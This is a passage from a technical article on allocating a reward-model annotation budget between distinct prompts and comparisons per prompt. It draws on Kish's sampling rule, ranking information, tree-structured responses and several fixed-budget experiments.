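Pettersson and Sisouphanthong take this rule from the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. If an input costs five times as much as a comparison, the best number of comparisons per input is about 3.4 for $\rho = 0.3$ and about 9.7 for $\rho = 0.05$. If inputs are free, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one comparison per input.

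The next table shows what a budget of 6,000 buys when a comparison costs 1 and an input costs 5.

| Comparisons per input | Inputs | Total comparisons | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 750 | 2,250 | 1,406 | 2,045 |
| 4 | 666 | 2,664 | 1,402 | 2,317 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 1,081 | 2,759 |
| 36 | 146 | 5,256 | 457 | 1,911 |

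Small departures from the best number of comparisons per input hardly matter, and even a bad guess at $\rho$ does limited damage. Planning for $\rho = 0.05$ and collecting 10 comparisons per input loses 23% of the achievable effective comparisons if the true value is 0.3. Collecting 3 per input when the true value is 0.05 loses 26%.

Pettersson and Sisouphanthong found much the same in a survey of spending in Laos, which interviewed 15 households per village for practical reasons. In towns, adding a village cost 3.9 times as much as adding a household. If $\rho$ was 0.05, the best number was 9 households per village, but interviewing 15 still achieved 94% of the best possible efficiency. If $\rho$ was 0.25, the best number was 4, and interviewing 15 achieved only 61%.

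For reward models, the cost of a comparison varies widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models trained partly on human judgements, reports that each annotated pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. If a new prompt with its responses costs a dollar (an invented figure), the best number of comparisons per prompt at $\rho = 0.3$ is 4.8 at the lowest price and 1.8 at the highest. If a robot scene takes 20 minutes to set up and each comparison takes 30 seconds, the best number at the same $\rho$ is about 10 per scene.

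Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, arrive at the same square root for a related problem. They want to estimate how well a language model scores on average, by drawing prompts and having the model write several responses to each. Processing a prompt has one cost and writing a response has another. The best number of responses per prompt is

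$$K^* \approx \max\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{response}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}}\right\}$$

This is Kish's rule, because $(1-\rho)/\rho$ equals the variance within inputs divided by the variance between them. But it applies to responses that a language model writes and a trained reward model scores. Tang and colleagues note that they derive no such rule for preference labels.

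### Where a reward model departs from the formula

The derivation concerns one number that all inputs share, but a reward model has to learn many things at once, each with its own $\rho$. For a shortcut that holds throughout a scene, like those in the previous section's toy model, $\rho = 1$ and the effective number is $n$, whatever the value of $m$. Evidence that annotators dislike garbled sentences, by contrast, may hardly depend on the prompt, so nearly every comparison counts in full. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong similarly warn that the best cluster size for one survey variable may be wrong for another.

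The best split also depends on how success is measured. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) uses simulated data to study how many items and ratings per item are needed to show that one model matches human judgements better than another. Extra ratings per item helped more than extra items for two metrics, including mean absolute error, but extra items helped more for a third metric based on counting wins. A developer who wants accurate score gaps on familiar prompts might therefore choose a different split from one who wants the right order on unfamiliar prompts.

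Input-specific effects are also sometimes worth learning. The formula treats $u_i$ as noise to average away, which makes sense if the reward model will never be applied to input $i$ again. But if a robot will work in one kitchen for years, its reward model should learn the peculiarities of that kitchen, and the ceiling of $n/\rho$ doesn't apply.

Part of $u_i$ may also be predictable. For example, a network that has already learned something about stains can account for why cold water suits a wine stain but hot water suits a greasy tray. Rutterford and colleagues point out that adjusting for known characteristics can lower $\rho$ in a trial. A good pretrained model may also lower $\rho$ in preference data, which would make repeated comparisons on one input more useful to it than to a network trained from scratch.

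A developer also can't take $\rho$ from a dataset of ratings. Ratings on the same prompt are correlated partly because some prompts get better answers than others. Comparisons within a prompt cancel that effect, as the first section showed, so their correlation may differ considerably from that of ratings. The developer has to estimate $\rho$ from comparisons, separately for each quantity of interest.

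The formula also requires inputs that are a random sample of those the model will judge. Tang and colleagues bound what happens when they aren't. Under their bound, the reward model's average error in use is at most its root-mean-square error on the training distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient $C$. If only the mix of prompts differs, with shares $q(x)$ in training and $p(x)$ in use, the coefficient is

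$$C = \sqrt{\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}}$$

Suppose half of the prompts in use are about programming but only 5% of the labelled ones are. Then $C = \sqrt{0.25/0.05 + 0.25/0.95} \approx 2.3$, so a training error of 0.10 could become an average error of up to 0.23. If the labelled data contained no programming prompts at all, $C$ would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing. A similar factor measures how far the responses have moved from those the annotators judged. Spending part of a budget on new responses to old prompts can therefore make sense if the language model's style has changed since the last round of labelling.

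*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives a theoretical result for training reward models, but it concerns the choice of raters rather than inputs. It derives an upper bound on a reward model's error when a fixed number of raters each supply the same number of examples. As the examples per rater increase, the bound levels off above zero. For a fixed total number of examples, the bound is lowest when each example comes from a new rater. This is the same pattern as with villages and households, although the actual error need not follow the bound.

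### How much information a ranking contains

The derivation above treats any two comparisons on the same input as equally correlated. But when comparisons are taken from a ranking, some follow logically from others. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A above C adds no new information.

Four responses can be ranked in $4! = 24$ ways, and $K$ responses can be ranked in $K!$ ways. Learning the annotator's ranking therefore yields at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

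| Responses ranked | Pairs | Possible orders | Most bits | Bits per pair | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 0.51 | 2.05 |

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine therefore hold no more information than about 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no answers. Dataset Q has 100 such rankings, so it contains at most about 1,850 bits, compared with 3,600 for dataset P. Each of Q's rankings also covers only one prompt.

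These are upper limits. If one of the nine responses is obviously terrible, we already know it will rank last, so we learn less from the ranking.

The last column of the table shows why developers use rankings anyway. To judge 36 pairs on 36 different prompts, annotators must read 36 prompts and 72 responses. Ranking nine responses to one prompt yields at most half as many bits, but annotators read only that prompt and the nine responses. When reading takes most of the time, ranking can be worthwhile, especially if $\rho$ is low.

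An annotator could also judge the pairs one at a time. Four responses form six pairs, so the judgements have $2^6 = 64$ possible outcomes. Only 24 of these match a ranking, and the other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Separate judgements can carry up to 6 bits, compared with 4.6 for a ranking. Cycles also show how often the annotator is unsure or inconsistent, which can't be seen from a ranking.

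A cheaper option is to ask only for the best response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends more candidates when human labels are scarce, and fewer candidates but more training examples when an automated judge makes labels cheap. Finding the best of $N$ candidates in a knockout tournament takes $N - 1$ pairwise comparisons, or seven for eight candidates, because every candidate except the winner has to lose once. The paper's argument for the human case rests partly on a lower figure of at most $\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ comparisons, or three for eight candidates, which is actually the number of rounds. Using more candidates is still reasonable for images, where an annotator can often spot the best of eight at a glance, but the case for it is weaker for long texts.

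### Tree-structured responses

After deciding how many responses to collect per prompt, a developer must still decide how those responses should differ. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of generating them in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*. Normally a language model writes each response independently, which they call a chain. In their alternative, the model writes several openings, continues each one in several ways, and repeats this to a fixed depth, producing a tree in which every path from the root to a leaf is a complete response. Two answers to a laundry question might share the opening "Blot the stain with a clean cloth" and then differ only on whether to use hot or cold water.

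Qiu and colleagues represent the possible responses as points in a network. Some links come from annotators' comparisons. Others connect responses that a pretrained model treats as similar, so learning the score of one gives information about the other. The reward model estimates the score gap between two responses by following a path of links between them, and each link adds some uncertainty. They then calculate how the average uncertainty falls as the number of comparisons, $D$, grows.

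The outcome depends on how diverse the task is and how reliable the similarity links are. For very diverse tasks, they assume that if the responses are split into $M$ groups, the uncertainty within a group shrinks in proportion to $M^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the similarity links also leave substantial uncertainty, trees do better by a factor of

$$\frac{(\log D)^{1-\alpha}}{\log \log D}$$

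If the similarity links are almost certain, chains do better by a factor of $(\log D)^{2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$. For less diverse tasks, neither has an advantage that grows with $D$.

Both factors grow very slowly. With 20,000 comparisons and $\alpha = 0.5$, they are about 1.4 in favour of trees and 2.5 in favour of chains. These figures are rough because the theory compares upper bounds and leaves out constant multipliers, which could easily outweigh either factor at realistic dataset sizes.

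Qiu and colleagues also tested the method on conversation, school mathematics and dialogue summaries. For each task they built a tree dataset and a chain dataset of about 20,000 pairs each, using GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They trained a reward model on each dataset, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, and had GPT-4 compare the two language models' answers to new prompts. The language model trained with the tree-based reward model won 74% of the comparisons on conversation, 63% on mathematics and 58% on summaries, an average of 65%.

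That is a sizeable gain from the same number of pairs, but the win rates are for language models after further training, so they don't measure how much more accurate the reward model was. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results. The labelling also differed for tree pairs, where GPT-4 saw the shared opening as context and compared only what followed. This may have made the labels cleaner, apart from any benefit of the tree structure itself. It also left 21% less text to compare on average, which would reduce labelling costs.

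More importantly for the budget question, the theory considers only one fixed prompt. Qiu and colleagues say that it extends easily to many prompts, but they don't work out how to divide a budget between prompts and responses. Under Kish's rule, trees could raise the best number of comparisons per prompt because each further comparison requires less reading, or lower it because shared openings may make the comparisons more alike.

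### Multiple responses per context

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, September 2026) gives a theoretical result that separates the benefit of more responses from the need for more inputs, but it concerns demonstrations rather than comparisons. The learner receives a series of inputs, each with one response from a demonstrator who may be good or bad. It receives no scores and is given only a set of $N$ candidate reward functions that includes the true one. In use, it returns $k$ responses to each new input, and only the best of them counts.

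The aim is to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's average reward, with a probability of failure no greater than $\delta$. For any $k$ of 2 or more, Chakraborty and Ma prove that the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\log N}{\log k} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Returning more responses shrinks the term with $\log N$ but doesn't change the $\log(1/\delta)$ term. With about a million candidate reward functions ($N = 2^{20}$), $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and ignoring the constant multiplier, the formula gives about 490 demonstrations for $k = 2$, 190 for $k = 16$ and 130 for $k = 1{,}024$. The number can't fall below 92, however large $k$ becomes. Since every demonstration comes with its own context, only more contexts can meet that minimum.

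Letting the learner return two responses instead of one has a separate benefit. Suppose a demonstrator gives answer $a$ slightly more often than answer $b$, and only the more common answer is correct. If their frequencies differ by order $\varepsilon$, a learner that must return one answer needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations to work out which is more common, while a learner that may return two can give both. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, had already found the $\log N/\log k$ improvement for demonstrators who are always optimal, and Chakraborty and Ma extend it to arbitrary ones. But if the learner has to match the demonstrator under all $N$ reward functions at once, the improvement disappears when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and the full $\log N$ is needed regardless of $k$.

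None of this gives a number of comparisons per prompt. In the theorem, $k$ is the number of responses the learner returns when it is used, whereas $m$ in Kish's rule is the number of comparisons collected on each training input. The assumption of a known, finite list of reward functions is also hard to apply to a neural network. Joshi and colleagues suggest counting 32 bits per parameter, which for a billion parameters makes $\log N$ as large as 32 billion. The $\log(1/\delta)$ term would then be negligible, and the bound would be far too large to guide a budget.

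But there is a simple reason to expect a term like $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ in any such problem, including those with comparisons. If a type of input makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of what the model will face, $n$ randomly drawn training inputs all miss it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To keep this below $\delta$, $n$ must be about $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. For a type that makes up 5% of inputs, the chance of missing it is 1% with 90 training inputs and 21% with 30, even if each of the 30 has 100 comparisons.

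## What have experiments with a fixed budget found?

Kish's rule requires the cost of a new input and the within-input correlation, but developers rarely know the correlation. They can instead split the same budget in several ways, train a model on each version and compare the results. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this for prompts and responses in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, and concluded that the budget is better spent on extra responses than on extra prompts.

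### More prompts or more responses?

Song and colleagues started from a public dataset in which people had compared two answers to each prompt for helpfulness or harmlessness. They added two more answers per prompt from the language models Curie and Alpaca. Placing one answer in a ranking counted as one annotation, so a budget of 2N annotations covered N prompts with two answers each, 2N/3 with three, or N/2 with four. They fine-tuned a language model on each dataset and used a reward model to score each model's answers to test prompts.

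The table gives the scores for OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the full rankings and tested on all parts of the dataset. The last two columns are calculated using the ranking arithmetic from the previous section.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Score, N = 24,000 | Score, N = 3,000 | Pairs | Most bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | N | 53.78 | 50.13 | N | 1.0N |
| 3 | 2N/3 | 54.67 | 50.76 | 2N | 1.7N |
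| 4 | N/2 | 55.30 | 52.28 | 3N | 2.3N |

Four responses beat two in every other combination that Song and colleagues tried, including those with a larger model, LLaMA-7B. Three responses didn't always beat two. At N = 3,000, LLaMA-7B scored 53.31 with two responses, 53.00 with three and 55.25 with four, but each setting had only one training run, so the difference between two and three could easily be chance. GPT-4 also favoured the settings with more responses when it judged LLaMA's answers directly.

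There are several reasons to doubt that a reward model would gain as much. First, the budget fixes the number of responses people read, but the number of comparisons triples from the top row to the bottom one. The rankings of four can hold up to 2.3 times as much information as the pairs. That is an advantage if reading is the main cost, but the experiment doesn't show that 24,000 comparisons on 4,000 prompts would beat the same number on 24,000 prompts.

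Song and colleagues also trained language models, which can gain from extra responses without learning anything more about preferences. In a second set of runs, they dropped the comparisons and trained each model only to imitate the top-ranked response. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, so the model has a better example to copy. At N = 24,000, going from two responses to four raised OPT-1.3B's score by 2.4 points with imitation and by 1.5 points with training on full rankings. In the other three combinations of model and budget, the gain from imitation was about two-thirds of the gain from full rankings. A reward model doesn't imitate responses, so this part of the gain probably wouldn't carry over to it.

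The labels were also unusual because the added answers had no human labels. Song and colleagues instead had one reward model rank all the responses, and used another from the same open-source project to score the results. A reward model always ranks the same responses the same way, whereas people make mistakes and change their minds. If the two reward models share a bias, such as one towards long answers, a ranking of four responses also gives the language model more chances to learn that bias, which then raises its test score.

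The third and fourth responses came from different language models that had not been tuned on human preferences, so they probably differed from the original two in style and quality. A developer who sampled two more answers from the same model would get less variety.

Finally, no setting had fewer than 1,500 prompts. The experiment compares 1,500 prompts with 3,000, and 12,000 with 24,000. It doesn't show whether 30 prompts with many responses would do as well as 300 with few. The overfitting described earlier should be worst when there are so few prompts.

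A count of prompts is also a crude measure of variety. In a separate test, Song and colleagues added 6,000 prompts to an existing 6,000, chosen either at random or because they shared few word sequences with existing prompts. Choosing for low overlap gave a higher score in five of six comparisons, but the average gain was only about 0.25 points. The selection rule used only two existing prompts at a time, so a more thorough search for unfamiliar prompts might do better.

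### Evidence from search and length prediction

Two groups have run fixed-budget experiments on tasks that resemble reward modelling but don't involve preferences. One group found a clear advantage in using more inputs.

In dense retrieval, a model scores passages against a search query and is trained to score relevant passages above irrelevant ones. In *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label which passages were relevant to about 400,000 web queries. They held the number of relevant-passage labels fixed and varied how many queries those labels covered. The bottom row of the table shows a reference run with a much larger budget.

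| Queries used | Labelled passages per query | Top-ten ranking score | Recall in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 29.83 | 93.60 |
| Half | 2 | 29.50 | 93.80 |
| A third | 3 | 27.81 | 93.65 |
| A quarter | 4 | 26.57 | 93.67 |
| All | Up to 4 | 30.57 | 94.82 |

The ranking score is the average across queries of one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or zero if none appears in the top ten, multiplied by 100. It fell steadily as the labels covered fewer queries. Recall, the share of relevant passages that appear in the first 1,000 results, hardly changed. So the narrower datasets taught the model roughly which passages belong to a query, but left it worse at ranking a good one first. The ranking score is the closer analogy for a reward model that has to pick the best of several answers.

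The reference run, which used all the queries with up to four labels each, helps to separate the two effects. Cutting the labels to one per query lowered the score by 0.74 points, while cutting the queries to a quarter lowered it by 4.00. Part of the second loss may come from shorter training, because the full run made three passes through all the queries and the smaller run made five passes through a quarter of them, so the full run processed 2.4 times as many queries in total. The second, third and fourth labels on a query also generally marked weaker passages than the first, because the labelling pipeline listed passages from most to least useful.

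The other task is predicting how long a language model's answer to a prompt will be, which helps operators allocate memory. The same prompt can produce answers of very different lengths, so the length of a single sampled answer is a noisy label. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, trained predictors on several sampled lengths per prompt and used fewer prompts to keep the total number of samples the same. They measured the error against the median length of 16 answers to each test prompt.

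They compared their results with TRAIL, an existing method that they trained on one sample from every prompt. In that comparison, both the method and the split differ. They also tested their own method trained on one sample from every prompt, which is a fairer baseline. Errors are in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Model and task | Samples per prompt | Error | Own method, one sample | TRAIL, one sample |
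|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, long documents | 3 | 57.83 | 65.44 | 67.91 |
| Llama, long documents | 5 | 40.80 | 43.45 | 48.11 |
| Qwen, chat | 3 | 128.31 | 130.60 | 138.46 |
| Llama, chat | 2 | 97.15 | 98.95 | 102.48 |

The gain on long documents was still substantial for Qwen and modest for Llama against the fairer baseline. On chat, the gain was about two tokens, no larger than the typical variation between training runs. One sample per prompt was best on mathematics problems. The model's repeated answers to the same problem varied least in length there, so extra samples had less noise to remove.

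A second sampled length measures the same quantity again, so it is more like a second annotator's judgement of the same pair than a new response to compare. The result supports repeated labelling when single labels are noisy, but it is less relevant to whether annotators should rank four responses or two.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

A budget can also go to pairs of responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* tests the argument, mentioned in the first section, that such pairs get more reliable labels because the two responses differ more in quality.

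A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true scores of responses to one prompt follow a bell curve with variance 1, and annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. They then pick the better of two random responses about 72.5% of the time. If the average score also varies from prompt to prompt with variance 1, a pair from two random prompts has twice the variance, and the figure rises to about 78%. (The paper's own figures for these two variances, 67.5% and 72.5%, are too low, because they leave out a factor of two in the variance of the gap.)

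The researchers generated responses with six language models on two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In place of human annotators, they used an existing reward model, with random errors added, to label 40,000 pairs for each training run. The two responses in a pair either answered the same prompt or came from two random prompts, each shown with its response. The researchers tested each trained reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 answers to each new prompt, then scoring its picks with the annotator model. The reward models trained on pairs from different prompts picked higher-scoring answers, even though the test only required comparing answers to the same prompt.

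To find out why, the researchers generated ten responses per prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses, which were close in quality, and the other pairing the best with the worst. With the middle-ranked pairs, training on comparisons within a prompt often produced a reward model that was little use for choosing answers, and adding comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. With the best-and-worst pairs, comparisons within a prompt left little room for improvement. Random pairs had score gaps closer to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so the researchers expect comparisons across prompts to help developers in practice.

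The weak point is the annotator, a reward model. It gives every response a number, so it can compare responses to different prompts, such as a laundry tip and a poem. But ordinary training leaves the level of its scores on each prompt undetermined, as the first section explained. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much this level varies. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, between 34% and 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores lay between prompts. For human ratings of the same responses, the estimate was −1%, effectively zero. The reward models therefore scored the answers to some prompts much higher than the answers to others, while people saw no overall difference.

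This matters because the whole advantage in the calculation above comes from differences between prompts. If people see no such differences, pairs from two prompts are no easier for them to judge than pairs from one, and their accuracy stays at 72.5%. In the original HelpSteer dataset, 26% of the variation in human ratings lay between prompts. If the variation within each prompt is the same as before, that would raise accuracy to about 75%, roughly half the gain in the first example. A simulated annotator whose scores differ widely between prompts could therefore exaggerate the benefit considerably. Human annotators might also apply different standards to a joke and a tax question, adding errors that the simulation leaves out.

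The case is stronger when developers want to filter responses to many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that nearly all of the shortfall in each reward model's selection on HelpSteer came from comparing responses to different prompts. Choosing better how many responses to keep from each prompt could have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points on the 0-to-4 scale. After that, correcting the order within prompts could have added only another 0.035 to 0.055 points.

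Training on prompt averages can also raise or lower a model's accuracy in ranking responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, as the first section reported, it slightly reduced this accuracy. In the experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, it raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.1%. Training on averages shuffled between prompts also raised it, to 66.4%, so not all of the gain came from knowing which prompts had good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also ran a preliminary test of whether better filtering leads to a better fine-tuned language model, and detected no difference.

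### Several annotators on the same pair

Developers can instead pay several people to judge one pair. Suppose the true score gap is 1, so that each annotator picks the better response with probability 0.73. A majority of three annotators is right with probability $0.73^2 \times (3 - 2 \times 0.73)$, or 82%. This improves the label but uses three judgements that could have gone to three different pairs.

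Under the Bradley–Terry model, three independent labels on one pair carry as much information as one label on each of three similar pairs, but the three pairs cover more responses. Repeating a label is worthwhile mainly when a new pair is hard to produce. Text pairs are usually easy to produce because a language model can write another response with little effort, and an additional annotator has to read the pair whether it is new or already labelled. In robotics, someone may have to reset the scene and run the arm again to produce a new pair, so getting a second label on an existing pair of recordings can take less work.

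Repetition can also show how divided people are. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, studied this with 3,113 sentence pairs from a dataset in which 100 people had judged each pair. They decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. This is another task related to reward modelling, but each pair is expected to have one right answer, whereas preferences may have none.

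Kohli trained a classifier on the proportions of annotators who chose each answer, using between 3 and 100 annotators per item. The baseline was a classifier trained only on the majority answer. For each number of annotators, the table shows the improvement over the baseline as a share of the improvement with 100 annotators. The first measure is how closely the predicted proportions matched the human ones, and the second is how well the classifier identified the items people disagreed about.

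| Annotators per item | Matching the proportions | Identifying disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three votes are enough to show roughly how popular the leading answer is, but they give little information about the smaller shares, so identifying disputed items takes more people. Still, the classifier learned more about human disagreement from the proportions of three annotators' votes than from the majority verdict. Much of the benefit came from keeping the split in the votes, which requires no extra annotation once several people have voted.

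Training on the full proportions brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy. Those classifiers named the most popular answer 77.8% of the time, against 76.9% for classifiers trained on the majority verdict. A reward model that only has to order responses correctly may therefore gain little from learning the exact split. But Kohli used the same 2,179 training items throughout, so the experiment can't show whether spending the money for the extra votes on new items would have helped more.

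### Choosing which pairs to label

In all the splits so far, the developer fixes the numbers of prompts and responses and otherwise treats pairs as interchangeable. In active learning, the developer instead trains a reward model on a first batch of labels, uses it to pick the most informative pairs from a large unlabelled pool, pays for labels on only those pairs, and repeats the process.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, adapted a measure from the classical theory of experimental design. Represent each response by a list of features $\phi$, and suppose the reward is a weighted sum of them. In a real reward model, $\phi$ is the output of the last layer before the score. The information that a batch of comparisons provides about the weights is then

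$$I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features in pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first response. Two things make a pair informative. Its responses should differ in their features, and the choice between them should be uncertain.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.20 for a score gap of 1, and 0.018 for a gap of 4. With the same feature difference, an even pair therefore counts about 14 times as much as one with a gap of 4. This limits the argument for comparing responses across prompts. Wider gaps produce fewer wrong labels, but the model learns very little from a predictable label. Using only even pairs would also fail, since two almost identical answers make an even pair but have almost no feature difference to learn from.

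Shen and colleagues look for the batch with the largest determinant of $I$, which rewards variety. Suppose there are two features, and each candidate pair differs by one unit in one feature, with either response equally likely to be preferred. If $n_1$ pairs test the first feature and $n_2$ the second, the determinant is $n_1 n_2/16$. For a batch of 100 pairs, that is 156 when the pairs are split evenly, 56 when they are split 90 to 10, and 0 when they all test the same feature. The criterion therefore penalises the kind of repetition that the within-input correlation describes, without requiring an estimate of $\rho$. Whether a comparison is worthwhile depends on what the batch already tests, regardless of whether its prompt is new.

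Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two rules based on this kind of design performed best and most consistently. Choosing pairs across prompts also made labelling considerably more efficient, as in the earlier experiments.

However, the method depends on the current model's features. If they don't distinguish safe advice about bleach from dangerous advice, $d_i$ will be close to zero for the pairs that could train the model to tell them apart, and the rule won't select them. The method also can only select from the pool it is given. A developer who starts with 100 prompts can use active learning to avoid redundant comparisons, but still needs other prompts to cover other subjects.

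### Responses per prompt in the test set

Developers face the same choice when they build a test set. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in a synthetic setting that including more responses per test prompt made a reward model's measured accuracy a better predictor of how well a language model trained with it would perform.

Two reward models can have the same accuracy on single pairs but differ in how well they pick the best response. In an invented example, two models each rank ten responses to every prompt. The first puts the fifth-best response at the top and keeps the rest in the correct order. The second always puts the best response first, but swaps third with fourth, fifth with sixth, seventh with eighth, and ninth with tenth. Both order 41 of the 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 91%. But when a developer uses them to choose an answer, the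 first picks the fifth-best every time and the second picks the best.

A test with one random pair per prompt gives the two models the same expected accuracy. If the test has all ten responses, the developer can check which one each model scores highest. More responses per test prompt don't replace a varied set of prompts, though, because a test on 20 prompts would still give an imprecise estimate of how often the model gives a good response the highest score on other prompts.

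### Why the best split varies

The number of prompts already in the dataset explains part of the disagreement. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, OPT-1.3B scored 47.64 with 1,500 prompts and two responses each. Doubling the prompts added 2.5 points, and doubling the responses added 4.6. With 12,000 prompts, the model scored 52.78, and doubling the prompts added 1.0 point while doubling the responses added 2.5. Both gains were smaller with the larger dataset, but the gain from adding prompts fell proportionally more.

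The number of inputs is only part of the explanation, because the retrieval model still gained from new queries after it had 100,000. Helpful answers have much in common across subjects, so a few thousand prompts may show most of what annotators like. Search queries have less in common, so knowing which passage answers a question about bridge tolls is little help with a question about kidney stones. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two experiments used different models and measures, but it fits the theory that a model needs more inputs when each one is less informative about the others.

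A second comparison on the same input must also add new information. Song and colleagues' extra responses came from other language models, and the retrieval labels went to progressively weaker passages for the same query. Annotators will often guess when responses are nearly interchangeable. Developers can then generate more varied responses or, if people can judge such comparisons sensibly, compare answers to different prompts. The length-prediction results suggest that a repeat judgement can be as useful as a new one when labels are noisy, but repeating helps less when a single label is already reliable.

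The result can depend on how long a prompt takes to read relative to a response. If they take equally long, annotators read 3N texts in Song and colleagues' setting with two responses per prompt, and 2.5N in the one with four. For the same amount of reading, the four-response setting could have had 20% more prompts, which would probably have widened its lead.

The same adjustment narrows the gap in retrieval, but would close it only if finding a new query cost about nine times as much as labelling a passage. Below that ratio, spending on new queries would still be better than spending on more labels per query. This rough estimate assumes that the ranking score rises by an equal amount each time the number of queries doubles, from 26.57 with a quarter of the queries to 30.57 with all of them, at four labels each. A dataset with four labels per query would then need about 77% of the queries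 to match the 29.83 from one label on every query, and the two datasets would cost the same at the nine-to-one ratio.

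## How many distinct inputs are enough?

The number of distinct inputs a reward model needs depends on what it has to get right. In the toy model of shortcuts, 30 scenes ruled out practically all of a million accidental shortcuts. Covering rare kinds of input takes far more. If one prompt in a thousand asks about drug doses, a developer needs about 4,600 randomly drawn prompts for a 99% chance of including at least one. The number also depends on how varied the inputs will be in use, and a chatbot encounters more variety than a robot that works in a single kitchen.

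Improvement usually does not stop suddenly. Each extra point of accuracy tends to require more inputs than the last, so a developer has enough when the next gain would not be worth the expense.

### What learning curves show

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured one of the first learning curves for language reward models, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of labellers' comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Each doubling of the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

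Eight times as much data added about 3.3 points. A model 3.6 times as large would have gained the same amount without any new labels. The first and third doublings of the data produced the same gain, but the first took 8,000 extra comparisons and the third took 32,000.

The curve shows the number of comparisons, not posts, and the two may have grown at different rates. The researchers sampled several summaries of each post, so one post could appear in several comparisons. Suppose each post had four comparisons and the smallest training set was a random eighth of the largest. The small set would include 41% of the posts, with about 1.2 comparisons each. Moving to the full set would multiply the number of posts by 2.4 and the comparisons per post by 3.3, and the curve couldn't separate the effects of these two increases. If every comparison used a different post, the whole gain would come with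 new inputs.

The posts were also less varied than their number suggests, since about two-thirds of those in the dataset concerned relationships. The reward models still generalised to news articles, which they had never trained on. The 1.3-billion-parameter model matched labellers' preferences on these articles 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

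### Quality against quantity

A learning curve can also be flat because the added data are poor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used an early mixture of 16 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the final training run on this mixture, an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, in average score across six benchmarks after training on only 1.8% of the data, or about 290,000 pairs. Training on an additional 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model.

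On their own, 290,000 labels may not be enough to build such a model, because human annotators, language-model judges and several generations of reward models had all helped to select or correct the data before that run began. The model beat a rival with 290,000 pairs, but more curated data kept improving its scores. Since the figure counts pairs, we can't tell from it how many distinct prompts the model had seen.

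Curation changed the choice of inputs as well as the labels. In each round, the researchers tested the current reward model on human-checked pairs and retrieved similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. They retrieved eight for each checked pair the model ordered wrongly. If the model gave the right answer a probability $p$ above 0.5, they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs for $p = 0.6$ and one for $p = 0.9$. The new data therefore came mostly from subjects on which the model was weak.

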